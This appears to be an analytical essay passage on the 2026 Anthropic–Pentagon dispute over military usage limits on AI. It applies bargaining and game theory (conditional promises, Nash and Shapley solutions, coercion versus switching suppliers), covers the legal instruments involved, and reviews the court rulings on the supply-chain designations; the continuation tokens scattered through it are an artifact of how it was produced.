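On 26 February, the day Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", to "put aside their differences and stand together", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The employees wanted both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

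The signatories understood the incentive to break ranks. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this could work only if none of them knew where the others stood. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed by that evening. More than 100 of Google's AI employees also asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits on its Gemini models, according to The Decoder. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the open letter eventually gathered nearly a thousand signatures. That is a small fraction of the two companies' staff, since Google's parent Alphabet alone employs nearly 200,000 people, but the signatories included people who are hard to replace.

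OpenAI's leadership seemed at first to agree with them. In a memo to staff that evening, Altman called the dispute "an issue for the whole industry" and said OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. But he also wrote that he would look for a deal to put OpenAI's models on classified networks, and Axios' sources said talks about such a deal had sped up during the dispute. OpenAI announced its agreement the next day.

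Google took longer but also signed. It had dropped its internal ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and its employees were asking it to restore those limits. Reports of its classified agreement appeared in the last week of April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Reflection, a start-up that makes open models, had also signed by 1 May, and the Pentagon said it would use all the companies' technology for "lawful operational use", according to DW.

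In March, 37 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. They signed in a personal capacity, so the brief did not commit their employers to anything. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal, Fortune (2026) reported.

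Microsoft (2026) went further and filed a brief in its own name supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Microsoft among the eight companies cleared less than two months later. A company can oppose a competitor's punishment and still sell to the government that imposed it, and it has a commercial interest in doing both.

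Tillipman credits the employees' open letter, along with a user boycott, with pushing OpenAI to strengthen its surveillance clause on 2 March. But neither Google nor OpenAI withheld its models. Even if both had, xAI would still have been willing, and the Pentagon would have had to decide whether Grok was good enough. That would have been a much harder test of the view that one willing developer is enough.

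### Whether conditional promises could hold

A developer that fears being undercut could promise to refuse if the others do. Whether it would keep the promise depends on how much it values preventing the use compared with winning the contract. If it values the contract more, the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If it values prevention more, the situation resembles a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to cooperate too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems behave in strategic situations, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

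If developers value prevention more than the contract, they are in a stag hunt, and conditional promises can help by reassuring each developer that the others will refuse. But the reassurance must be stronger when there are more companies. Suppose a developer values preventing the use twice as much as the contract, and a refusal achieves nothing unless every developer joins it. The developer will then refuse only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that all its rivals will. It therefore needs to be 50 per cent confident in a single rival, but 71 per cent confident in each of two independent rivals, 84 per cent in each of four, and 93 per cent in each of nine.

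If the developers value the contract more than prevention, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and knowing where the others stand does not help. A developer that is sure its rivals will refuse has even more reason to sell, because it can charge more. In their letter, the employees assumed that the companies mainly lacked information. OpenAI's agreement is some evidence against this, since Anthropic had refused publicly the day before. But xAI had already signed, so OpenAI may have thought that holding out would prevent nothing.

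Repeated dealings might sustain a promise without an enforcer. Suppose prevention is worth 4 a year to each developer. A developer that breaks its promise earns 10 in the first year, then 2 a year once its rivals start selling too and competition cuts its profit. It does better to keep its promise if it values next year's profit at more than 75 per cent of this year's. If the first year's reward is 25, that threshold rises to about 91 per cent. The promise is therefore hardest to keep when many others are keeping it, because the reward for breaking it is largest then.

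This arrangement also depends on rivals threatening to punish whoever sells first by selling for the prohibited use themselves. A company that refuses because it thinks the use is wrong won't do that and can't credibly threaten to, so the companies most committed to a common front are the least able to enforce it.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina find a related weakness in their model of consensus. In one version, two members cooperate because any breach would end all meaningful agreement between them. That threat stops being credible if members are free to propose something more modest after a breach, because the proposer gains by doing so. Members can keep the threat credible by restricting what may be proposed or by penalizing departures. The model concerns treaty members, not competing sellers, but an AI developer can similarly settle for a weaker clause and still claim to have kept its red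 lines.

A workable promise would therefore need identical wording for every company and someone able to read the contracts. It would also have to allow for developers that were never going to join. A promise to refuse only if every rival refuses would have lapsed as soon as xAI signed, before the employees had published their letter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could instead each have promised to refuse as long as the other two did, and gambled that the Pentagon would not settle for Grok. An explicit agreement among competitors not to supply a customer might also breach antitrust law, whereas independent decisions generally do not.

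Rozenshtein, like Sanders and Schneier, wants legislators to set the limits instead. He suggests that Congress specify which AI systems the military may buy, under what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into them. Limits on the buyer would apply whichever company won the contract, so the military could not escape them by finding a more willing supplier.

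## The view that a supplier the state cannot replace can hold it to terms

Until legislators set such limits, a company that objects to a use has to rely on its own bargaining position. Some people think a company can hold a government to terms if the government has no good replacement for the company's model. During the dispute, the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that Anthropic "has some leverage" because Claude had until recently been the only large language model authorised for classified projects.

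People close to the Pentagon partly agreed. In mid-February a defence official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) cites sources who expected the military to need at least three months to get an equally powerful tool onto its classified networks. Some of these people may have wanted to encourage a deal, but the replacement took about seven months.

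Economists call a supplier pivotal if all the others together could not meet the buyer's demand. Claude was pivotal on the classified networks in February. Economists developed bargaining theory mainly to explain prices and wages, but it can also be used to work out how much a pivotal supplier can ask for.

### How two parties divide a gain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two parties who would both gain from a deal but want to divide the gain differently. Each party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if they don't agree. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over these payoffs. If they can transfer value freely and neither minds risk more than the other, they split the gain equally.

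Suppose a model is worth 100 to a state, costs the developer nothing to supply, and neither side gets anything without a deal. Each then gets 50. The developer cannot take everything, even though the state cannot replace it, because it earns nothing unless the state agrees.

Now suppose the state could get a model worth 40 elsewhere. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue in *An outside option experiment* that an outside option affects the deal only if the party would really take it. The state already expects 50, so a threat to leave for 40 is empty and the split stays equal. The conventional treatment, which they call naive, would take 40 as the state's disagreement payoff and split the remaining 60, leaving the state with 70 and the developer with 30. If the alternative is worth 80, the threat is real, and the developer has to leave the state with 80 and keep 20. When they tested their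 prediction in an experiment, it compared well with the conventional one.

| Value of the state's alternative | Developer's share if the two split the gain over the alternative | Developer's share under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 80 | 10 | 20 |

The principle favours the developer, because the state gains nothing from a poor alternative, and even a good one only limits what the developer can take.

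Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, study two parties who take turns making offers and settle either because they lose by waiting or because the talks might break down. As these pressures become very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, provided the disagreement payoffs are chosen correctly. If delay is the main pressure, the correct payoffs are what each side gets while the talks continue, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in their survey, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. In a wage dispute, for example, these are what the employer and the workers each receive during the strike.

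Anthropic kept supplying Claude during the dispute, so the Pentagon lost little. Suspending service would have put far more pressure on the government, but it would also have confirmed the Pentagon's fear of depending on the company.

The outside-option principle assumes that a party can walk out only after hearing and refusing an offer. If a party can instead walk out as soon as the other side refuses its offer, it can present that offer as final, and the model no longer gives a single answer. The survey also notes that the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options in a related model.

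### What a second supplier does to the first

The Shapley value extends this reasoning to more than two parties. Suppose the parties join a group one at a time in random order, and each receives the value its arrival adds. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it would receive across all possible orders.

Suppose one state and *n* developers with identical models enter a room in random order. A deal worth 1 requires the state and any one developer, and each party's share is the probability that its arrival makes the deal possible. A developer's arrival does this only if the state enters first and that developer enters second. The state is first with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and that developer is next with probability 1/*n*, so the developer's share is 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). The state's arrival makes the deal possible whenever it is not first, so the state's share is *n*/(*n* + 1).

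| Number of developers | Share of each developer | Share of all developers together | Share of the state | Share of each developer in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 |

The last column uses a stricter test. A division is in the core if no group of parties could do better by leaving and making a deal among themselves. With a single developer, every split is in the core, because neither side can do anything without the other. With two, suppose the first developer receives 0.1. The state and the second developer could then make a deal without it and share that 0.1. The same is true of any positive amount for either developer, so the only division in the core gives the state everything.

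Which result is more realistic depends on how the state negotiates. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein consider one seller facing two buyers. If the roles are reversed, so that one state is buying from two developers, a state that puts its terms to both at once gets the benefit of full competition, as in the core. If the state negotiates with one developer at a time and can switch to the other only when it is the state's turn to make an offer, the weaker developer has no effect on the outcome, because switching to it is no better for the state than making another offer to the stronger one. A procedure in which the parties can buy one another's bargaining rights leads to the Shapley value.

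The Pentagon's approach in February most resembled simultaneous bidding. It was already negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI over classified work while it argued with Anthropic, and it wanted all four companies to accept the same "all lawful purposes" standard.

A sole developer loses most of its leverage when a second one enters the market. Its share falls by two-thirds under the Shapley value and to zero in the core. A fifth developer reduces the Shapley share of each of the other four by less than 0.02. Reducing the number of equally good developers from five to three would therefore do very little to preserve companies' power to refuse.

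The five developers would do better by bargaining together, because they would share 0.50 instead of 0.17. But each still has the incentives to break away described earlier.

### When the suppliers are not equally good

Real models differ in quality, so a leading developer can keep some leverage even with several rivals. Suppose the best developer's model is worth 100 to the state, the second developer's is worth 80, and an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw is worth 60. Setting aside switching costs and coercion, if the second developer is willing to sell without conditions, the leader can impose conditions that reduce its model's value to the state by up to 20. If the second developer also refuses, the state's best alternative is the open-weight model, and that limit rises to 40.

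The second developer may instead sell with conditions of its own. If these lower its model's value to the state by 10, to 70, the leader can impose conditions that lower the value of its own model by up to 30. OpenAI's position could have this effect. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that OpenAI restated its three red lines in July 2026 as limits on its defence contracts. If those limits bind, the Pentagon cannot use OpenAI to escape similar limits from another company. But if they rule out only what the law already forbids, as the published clauses mostly suggest, they barely restrict the Pentagon and do not change a rival's leverage.

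The outside-option principle gives the same figures of 20 and 40, because alternatives worth 80 and 60 are both better for the state than an equal split. It gives a different answer when the fallback is poor. If the open-weight model were worth only 30 and both developers refused, the state would accept conditions that left it up to 70 worse off rather than fall back on that model. But two equally patient parties would settle on 50 with or without that fallback. To get more than 50, the leader would have to convince the state that its demand was final.

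A supplier will find it difficult to convince a buyer that its terms are final. Binmore and colleagues follow the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting that bargainers can often bind themselves to a demand. The other side can dismiss a final offer as bluster unless the party making it would prefer no deal to a worse one. A company that sells only for profit rarely has that preference. A company that thinks the excluded use is seriously wrong may prefer to lose the contract, which makes its demand easier to believe.

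### Bargaining over a use instead of a price

Suppose a developer's model is worth 20 more to the state than its rival's. The developer can use that margin to charge more, to impose conditions, or both. If it charges 12 more than the rival, only 8 of the margin is left, and the state will switch to the rival rather than accept a condition that reduces the model's value by 15. A company that cares about excluding a use should therefore be willing to sell cheaply.

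Compromise is harder over an exclusion than over money, where two companies can usually find a figure between their positions, but the right wording can sometimes achieve it. On 4 March, five days after Hegseth announced the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" to agreed language, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The next day, Michael announced that there was no active negotiation.

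The state could also pay the developer to drop an exclusion. If the exclusion costs the state 15 and is worth 10 to the developer, both would gain from a payment of 12. Economists would expect such a deal whenever the excluded use is worth more to the state than the exclusion is to the developer. A developer that holds to the exclusion on principle won't accept the payment, so the exclusion stands as long as it costs the state less than switching suppliers would.

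Anthropic has practical as well as moral reasons to refuse such a payment. Understanding AI notes that the company's reputation as the most safety-focused developer has helped it recruit leading researchers, and that Amodei was under a lot of internal pressure to stand firm. If people who joined because of its focus on safety left, a payment from the Pentagon could not easily make up for losing them.

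Axios described a possible deal in which Anthropic would have agreed to wording about lawful use and donated to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings scheme for children, or backed other policies that both sides supported. In return for a compromise, the Pentagon would have gained something unrelated to Claude. Widening a deal in this way can help when the two sides are stuck on one subject, but it also brings the company closer to buying political favour.

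The state may care more about the precedent than about the contract. In Gold (2026), *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business*, a senior official says the dispute was always about "one fundamental principle", the military's freedom to use technology for all lawful purposes. Suppose the state loses uses worth only 5 by accepting an exclusion, but expects four other suppliers to demand exclusions of the same size if it agrees. It then counts the loss as 25, which exceeds the leader's margin of 20, so it switches suppliers.

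The California judge who struck down one of the designations in August found that the Pentagon had acted "based on a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic, Freedom Bunker reports. The appeals court that upheld the parallel designation in September rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Adevărul. If the California judge was right, the Pentagon accepted a worse result in this negotiation to get better terms in others, and Claude's value to it was a poor guide to what it would concede.

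Both sides had also made it hard for themselves to back down. A source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that his bottom line was "all lawful uses", while Amodei had said in public that he could not accept the Pentagon's terms "in good conscience". In a game that Nash devised in 1953, each party names a final demand, and if the demands are incompatible, each gets only what it would have without a deal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also describe a later model by Vincent Crawford in which the parties do not know in advance how much they will lose by backing down. In that model, talks can fail even when a deal would benefit both, and increasing the loss from backing down need not make failure less likely. A public stand may therefore make a refusal more credible without making an agreement more likely.

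### Whether the developer can afford to refuse

A refusal is credible only if the developer would rather lose the contract than drop the condition. If it earns a profit of 20 from the state and values the condition at 12, the state can threaten to leave and expect it to give way. If the profit is only 5, the threat fails. The same lead over rivals that lets a developer impose conditions also lets it earn more from the state, which gives it more to lose by refusing.

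The state's power as a buyer depends on its share of the developer's revenue. A company that gets most of its income from defence contracts might have to lay off researchers and fall behind if it lost those contracts. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, less than 1 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

But the state can influence much more revenue than it spends. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that a designation would require the many companies that do business with the Pentagon to certify that they did not use Claude in their own work. In March, insiders expected a lasting blacklisting to cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years, according to Axios. The designation was narrower than Hegseth had announced, and the company's revenue grew quickly anyway. If the Pentagon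 had carried out its threat in full, far more than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue would have been at risk.

Other customers strengthen the developer's position further when it cannot serve everyone. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a market in which buyers and sellers meet at random and bargain in pairs. As it becomes easier to find a new partner, the sellers' share of each deal approaches the proportion of buyers among all traders. With 90 buyers and 10 sellers, sellers get about 90 per cent. Each seller in their market has one item, whereas a developer can usually supply the same AI model to many customers at once. The comparison is closer when computing power is short, because the developer must then choose whom to serve, and losing the state as a customer frees capacity for someone else.

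A company can also show that it is willing to lose money by giving up business elsewhere. Anthropic has passed up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it*, which draws on a statement by Amodei. The amount is the company's own estimate, and giving up Chinese business also pleased many people in Washington. Losing the Pentagon contract was stronger evidence because it brought Anthropic no similar goodwill from the government. Whatever the Pentagon believed in January, the next government to negotiate with Anthropic has good reason to take its refusals seriously.

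### How long the leverage lasts

A developer has leverage only while the state cannot replace it. Suppose the state needs six months to bring in an equally good rival, and would lose 10 units of value a month if it had no model in the meantime. The state would then lose 60 in total by refusing the developer's terms. If the developer asks for a condition that binds the state for five years, the state will accept only if it loses no more than 1 a month over the 60 months. If the state can leave whenever it likes, it will accept a condition under which it loses up to 10 a month, prepare the replacement while it uses the developer's model, and leave after six months. In both cases the developer can impose a total loss of no more than 60, so a temporary lead is most useful against urgent uses.

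In the model of alternating offers, the more patient party also gets the larger share. If a month's delay reduces the deal's value by 3 per cent for the state and 1 per cent for the developer, the developer gets three-quarters of the gain. A government about to go to war is impatient, and so is a developer that needs the contract to pay its staff. The Pentagon was in a great hurry in late February, but Anthropic's promise of continued supply removed most of the pressure on the Pentagon to concede.

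A supplier can also lose its leverage sooner by using it. After the US raid in January that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the question routine, while the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael feared that a safeguard might stop the software in the next operation, which led to what he later called a "whoa moment". Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that by 19 February the dispute had added urgency to the Pentagon's talks about bringing other companies onto the classified networks.

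The technical work of replacing a model slows a state's switch to another supplier. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that the military has to remove each integration piece by piece. A developer whose model is built into many systems therefore keeps some leverage even after a rival has matched that model, at least the first time the state has to make such a replacement.

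A developer can regain leverage by releasing a better model. In March, Axios expected Anthropic's next models to make the government more eager for a deal. People involved in the talks thought that if Hegseth and Amodei had not been in charge, Claude would have been the military's default AI "until something superior comes along". When Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, the White House chief of staff arranged to meet Amodei. The Decoder's *The White House weighs whether Anthropic's Mythos is too valuable* reports that a source told Axios it would be grossly negligent for the government to pass up the technology.

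### Whether governments bargain like other buyers

One objection to this view is that a government will not give up a principle to get a better product. The Pentagon's conduct partly supports this objection. During a war, it gave up the model that insiders considered best for warfare over two exclusions that Anthropic believed had never affected a mission. An ordinary corporate customer would probably have signed and then taken its time finding a second supplier.

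The Pentagon may have strongly objected to setting a precedent. But if we infer such an objection whenever a state and a supplier fail to agree, the theory fits any outcome and so predicts nothing. The theory is more useful for comparing cases. Other things being equal, a state should concede more when its next best option is worse, when it is in a hurry, and when the condition sets less of a precedent. The Pentagon's acceptance of OpenAI's limits just after it lost Claude is consistent with this.

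Agencies within a government also differ in how much they need a supplier. According to The Decoder's *White House moves to restore Anthropic access after Pentagon standoff*, the White House was drafting guidance in April that would let federal agencies work with Anthropic again despite the Pentagon's designation. It quoted a source who called this a way to "save face and bring em back in". The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was already using Mythos. An administration official said there was progress with the White House but none with the Department of War, according to Attack of the Fanboy, citing Axios.

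Because of its lead, Anthropic was therefore negotiating with much of the government again, but it had not won the argument that started the dispute. These agencies mainly wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in networks, which Anthropic did not object to. Their interest shows that a government will work around its own blacklist to get a valuable model, but it is only weak evidence that a government would accept a ban on something it wanted to do. In November, Michael was still complaining about the company's terms.

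Unlike most ordinary customers, a government can also change what the developer gets if the talks fail. In April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, officials cited security, and some worried that the company lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without hampering the government's own use.

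In June, the government banned foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models after learning that users could bypass the safeguards on one of them, and the company shut down access to both, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Works to Strike Deal With White House on Mythos Ban* (2026). Neither measure was openly a response to Anthropic's exclusions. But a developer that relies on commercial revenue to withstand the loss of a government contract has to consider that the same government can restrict that revenue. In the earlier example, the state and the developer each got 50 because neither had anything without a deal. Suppose the state can and would make the developer lose 40 from its other business if talks fail. Nash's solution then gives the state 70 and the developer 30, even though the state still has no other supplier.

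## The view that an irreplaceable supplier will be coerced or captured

A state that would lose heavily by switching developers also has the most to gain from controlling its current one. People who hold this view accept that a long lead gives a company leverage, but expect the state to respond with force more often than with concessions. The state can coerce the company over a single refusal, or capture it by gaining lasting control over its decisions through ownership, law, dependence or threats.

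### Why scarcity invites coercion

Coercion can fail, so a state has to weigh the trouble an attempt would cause against its chance of success. Suppose an attempt causes 10 units of legal and political trouble and works half the time, and the state switches to a rival if it fails. If switching would cause 40 units of trouble, trying coercion first causes 30 on average (10 from the attempt plus half of 40), which is better than switching immediately. If switching would cause only 15, trying coercion first causes 17.5 on average, and the state does better to switch immediately. In general, coercion is worth trying when the trouble from an attempt is less than the trouble from switching multiplied by the chance of success. A developer that becomes harder to replace therefore becomes a more attractive target, even if it is no easier to coerce than before.

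The state may also want control over what other people do with the model. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states exploit private networks, which they called "weaponized interdependence". Payments and data tend to flow through a few hubs, which companies mostly built for commercial reasons. Farrell and Newman argued that a state with jurisdiction over a hub can gather information from what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or deny its adversaries access (the chokepoint effect), as summarised by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. US officials obtained SWIFT's records after the attacks of September 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. Farrell and Newman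 add that, besides jurisdiction, a state needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub.

A frontier developer could become a hub of this kind, because foreign companies and governments send it their data and build their work around its models. The US government used a chokepoint in June when it banned foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models. If there are only three frontier developers, officials can watch or cut off most users of the best models by supervising three companies, but if there were fifty, they would have to supervise them all, since users could move to any they missed.

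The chip supply chain, however, is more concentrated than the market for frontier models. Akimitsu puts the HHI for the use of frontier models near 1,150, about the same as in a market of nine equal firms. That figure overstates the number of real alternatives, because many of the dozen or so providers it covers are some way behind the best. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print leading-edge chips all come from one company. A state that can cut off the supply of chips can put pressure on every developer at once, however many there are. Akimitsu also cites a model by Clayton and colleagues in which a dominant state extracts concessions by coordinating threats across several economic relationships. A developer that could withstand a threat to its chips, export licences or contracts alone might give in if a government threatened all three together.

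### When fewer developers help and when they hurt

Concentration can help and hurt a refusal at the same time, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that with two developers, switching suppliers would burden the state by 40 units and coercion by 15. With five developers, the burden of switching falls to 5, because a close substitute is available. The burden of coercion rises to 25, because there are more companies to watch and the coerced company's researchers have more places to go. The state takes the less burdensome course, so the heaviest condition it would tolerate is 15 with two developers and 5 with five. A developer in the two-company market can therefore impose a condition three times as burdensome, even though it is easier to coerce.

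The next table extends the example to other numbers of developers, again with invented figures. It also adds a second assumption, that coercion becomes easier as the number of developers rises.

| Developers | Cost of switching | Coercion cost, if it rises with the number of developers | Costliest condition tolerated | Coercion cost, if it falls with the number of developers | Costliest condition tolerated |
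|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 35 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 22 | 10 | 28 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

If coercion becomes harder as developers are added, a refusal is strongest when there are three. With fewer developers, the state would rather coerce than switch to another supplier, and with more, it would rather switch. A refusal can be strongest at an intermediate number only if switching becomes easier and coercion harder as the market grows, and the state's preference changes from coercion to switching at some point along the way.

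If coercion instead does the government less harm as developers are added, a sole developer can impose the most burdensome condition. The former national security officials who supported Anthropic gave a reason to expect this: a government that cripples a scarce supplier damages its own access to the technology. The burden a company can impose also doesn't peak at an intermediate number of developers if coercion does the government little harm however many there are. If forcing any company to comply would set a state back by 3 units, the state would tolerate a condition that set it back by at most 3, whether it faced one developer or five.

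Nobody has measured how the number of AI developers affects how hard it is for a government to coerce one of them. That difficulty depends heavily on what the law allows, which in the United States varies a good deal from one legal instrument to another.

### What US law lets the government compel

The Defense Production Act comes closest to compelling a company to provide a service. Its priorities power lets the president require a company to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill them before other work. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he might use the Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He did not use it, so no court has decided whether the Act allows this.

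Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, Anthropic would have had two arguments for rejecting an order. Unless the department directs otherwise, a company may reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the company does not supply what was ordered. Anthropic could have argued that the two exclusions had always been among its terms for the Pentagon, and that it did not sell a model trained for the excluded uses. The government could have replied that Claude was an existing product and that a limit on its use was not a term of sale.

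The value of such an order would also depend on how the developer enforces its limits. The California court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, and had no technical means to enforce its usage policy there. So an order setting aside the contract's limits might have been enough for any task the model would already do. If the model's training led it to refuse a task, the government would have needed Anthropic's engineers to train another model.

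The government cannot use either of the two supply-chain designations to force a company to supply anything. Congress enacted the first, now section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 to protect defence computer systems from sabotage. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. He cannot use it to exclude the supplier from other agencies or to stop defence contractors from buying its products for unrelated work.

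The second comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which the Yale Journal on Regulation describes as rarely used. An exclusion under that Act applies contract by contract. Mondaq (2026) explains that a contractor must remove Anthropic's products only after a Pentagon contracting officer directs it to in writing. The contractor may still use Claude in commercial or back-office work unrelated to the contract. But it must make a "reasonable inquiry" before certifying that it is not using Claude on the contract, and some companies may find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether.

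Officials can claim more power than the law gives them. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to tell military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. But at a hearing in March, its lawyers would not agree to an injunction against that part of his announcement. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by declining to hire companies that ignored it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence.

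### Gaining influence through licences and shares

A government can also gain influence over a company without ordering it to do anything. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grant money it had already awarded but not yet paid. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But it received the right to buy another 5 per cent at a fixed price if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business, which makes one of the company's biggest strategic choices more expensive.

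In the same month, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 chip sales in China in return for export licences. Critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But a company that needs a licence has little reason to challenge the payment in court, since it could lose the sales while the case went on.

Both arrangements are evidence of how a state can acquire a lasting interest in a company that it regulates and buys from, though neither let the government dictate what the company sold to the military. A developer that needed permission to export its models, or to give foreign customers access to them, could face a similar bargain and might have to give up a usage restriction in return. The White House's objections to wider access to Mythos suggest that officials already regard the release of a powerful model as partly their decision.

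A government that owned shares in a developer would also lose money by punishing it. At Anthropic's first-day value of about $1.75 trillion, a 10 per cent stake would be worth $175 billion, and a punishment that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost the government $35 billion. Ownership therefore makes damaging the company less attractive, but gives officials more opportunities to pressure it in private.

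### How two courts read the same dispute

The designations ended up in different courts because Congress provided a different route for challenging each one.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the technology an agency buys |
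| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

On 26 March, Lin provisionally blocked the California designation and the wider bans. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Her August ruling made the block permanent. She found that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access a model once it was running on military systems, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it could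 not trust Anthropic, and its only justification for this was a four-page memorandum by Michael.

Lin also found that the government had broken its own procedures. The law required officials to consider less intrusive measures, but nothing in the record showed that they had. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Lin saw signs that the security rationale was a pretext in Michael's hopeful email of 4 March, sent the day after the formal designation, and in the earlier threat to declare Claude essential under the Defense Production Act.

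The judge also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. However, she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, replied that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an important vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument.

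That court had refused in April to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges at the May hearing questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition to protect its position (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

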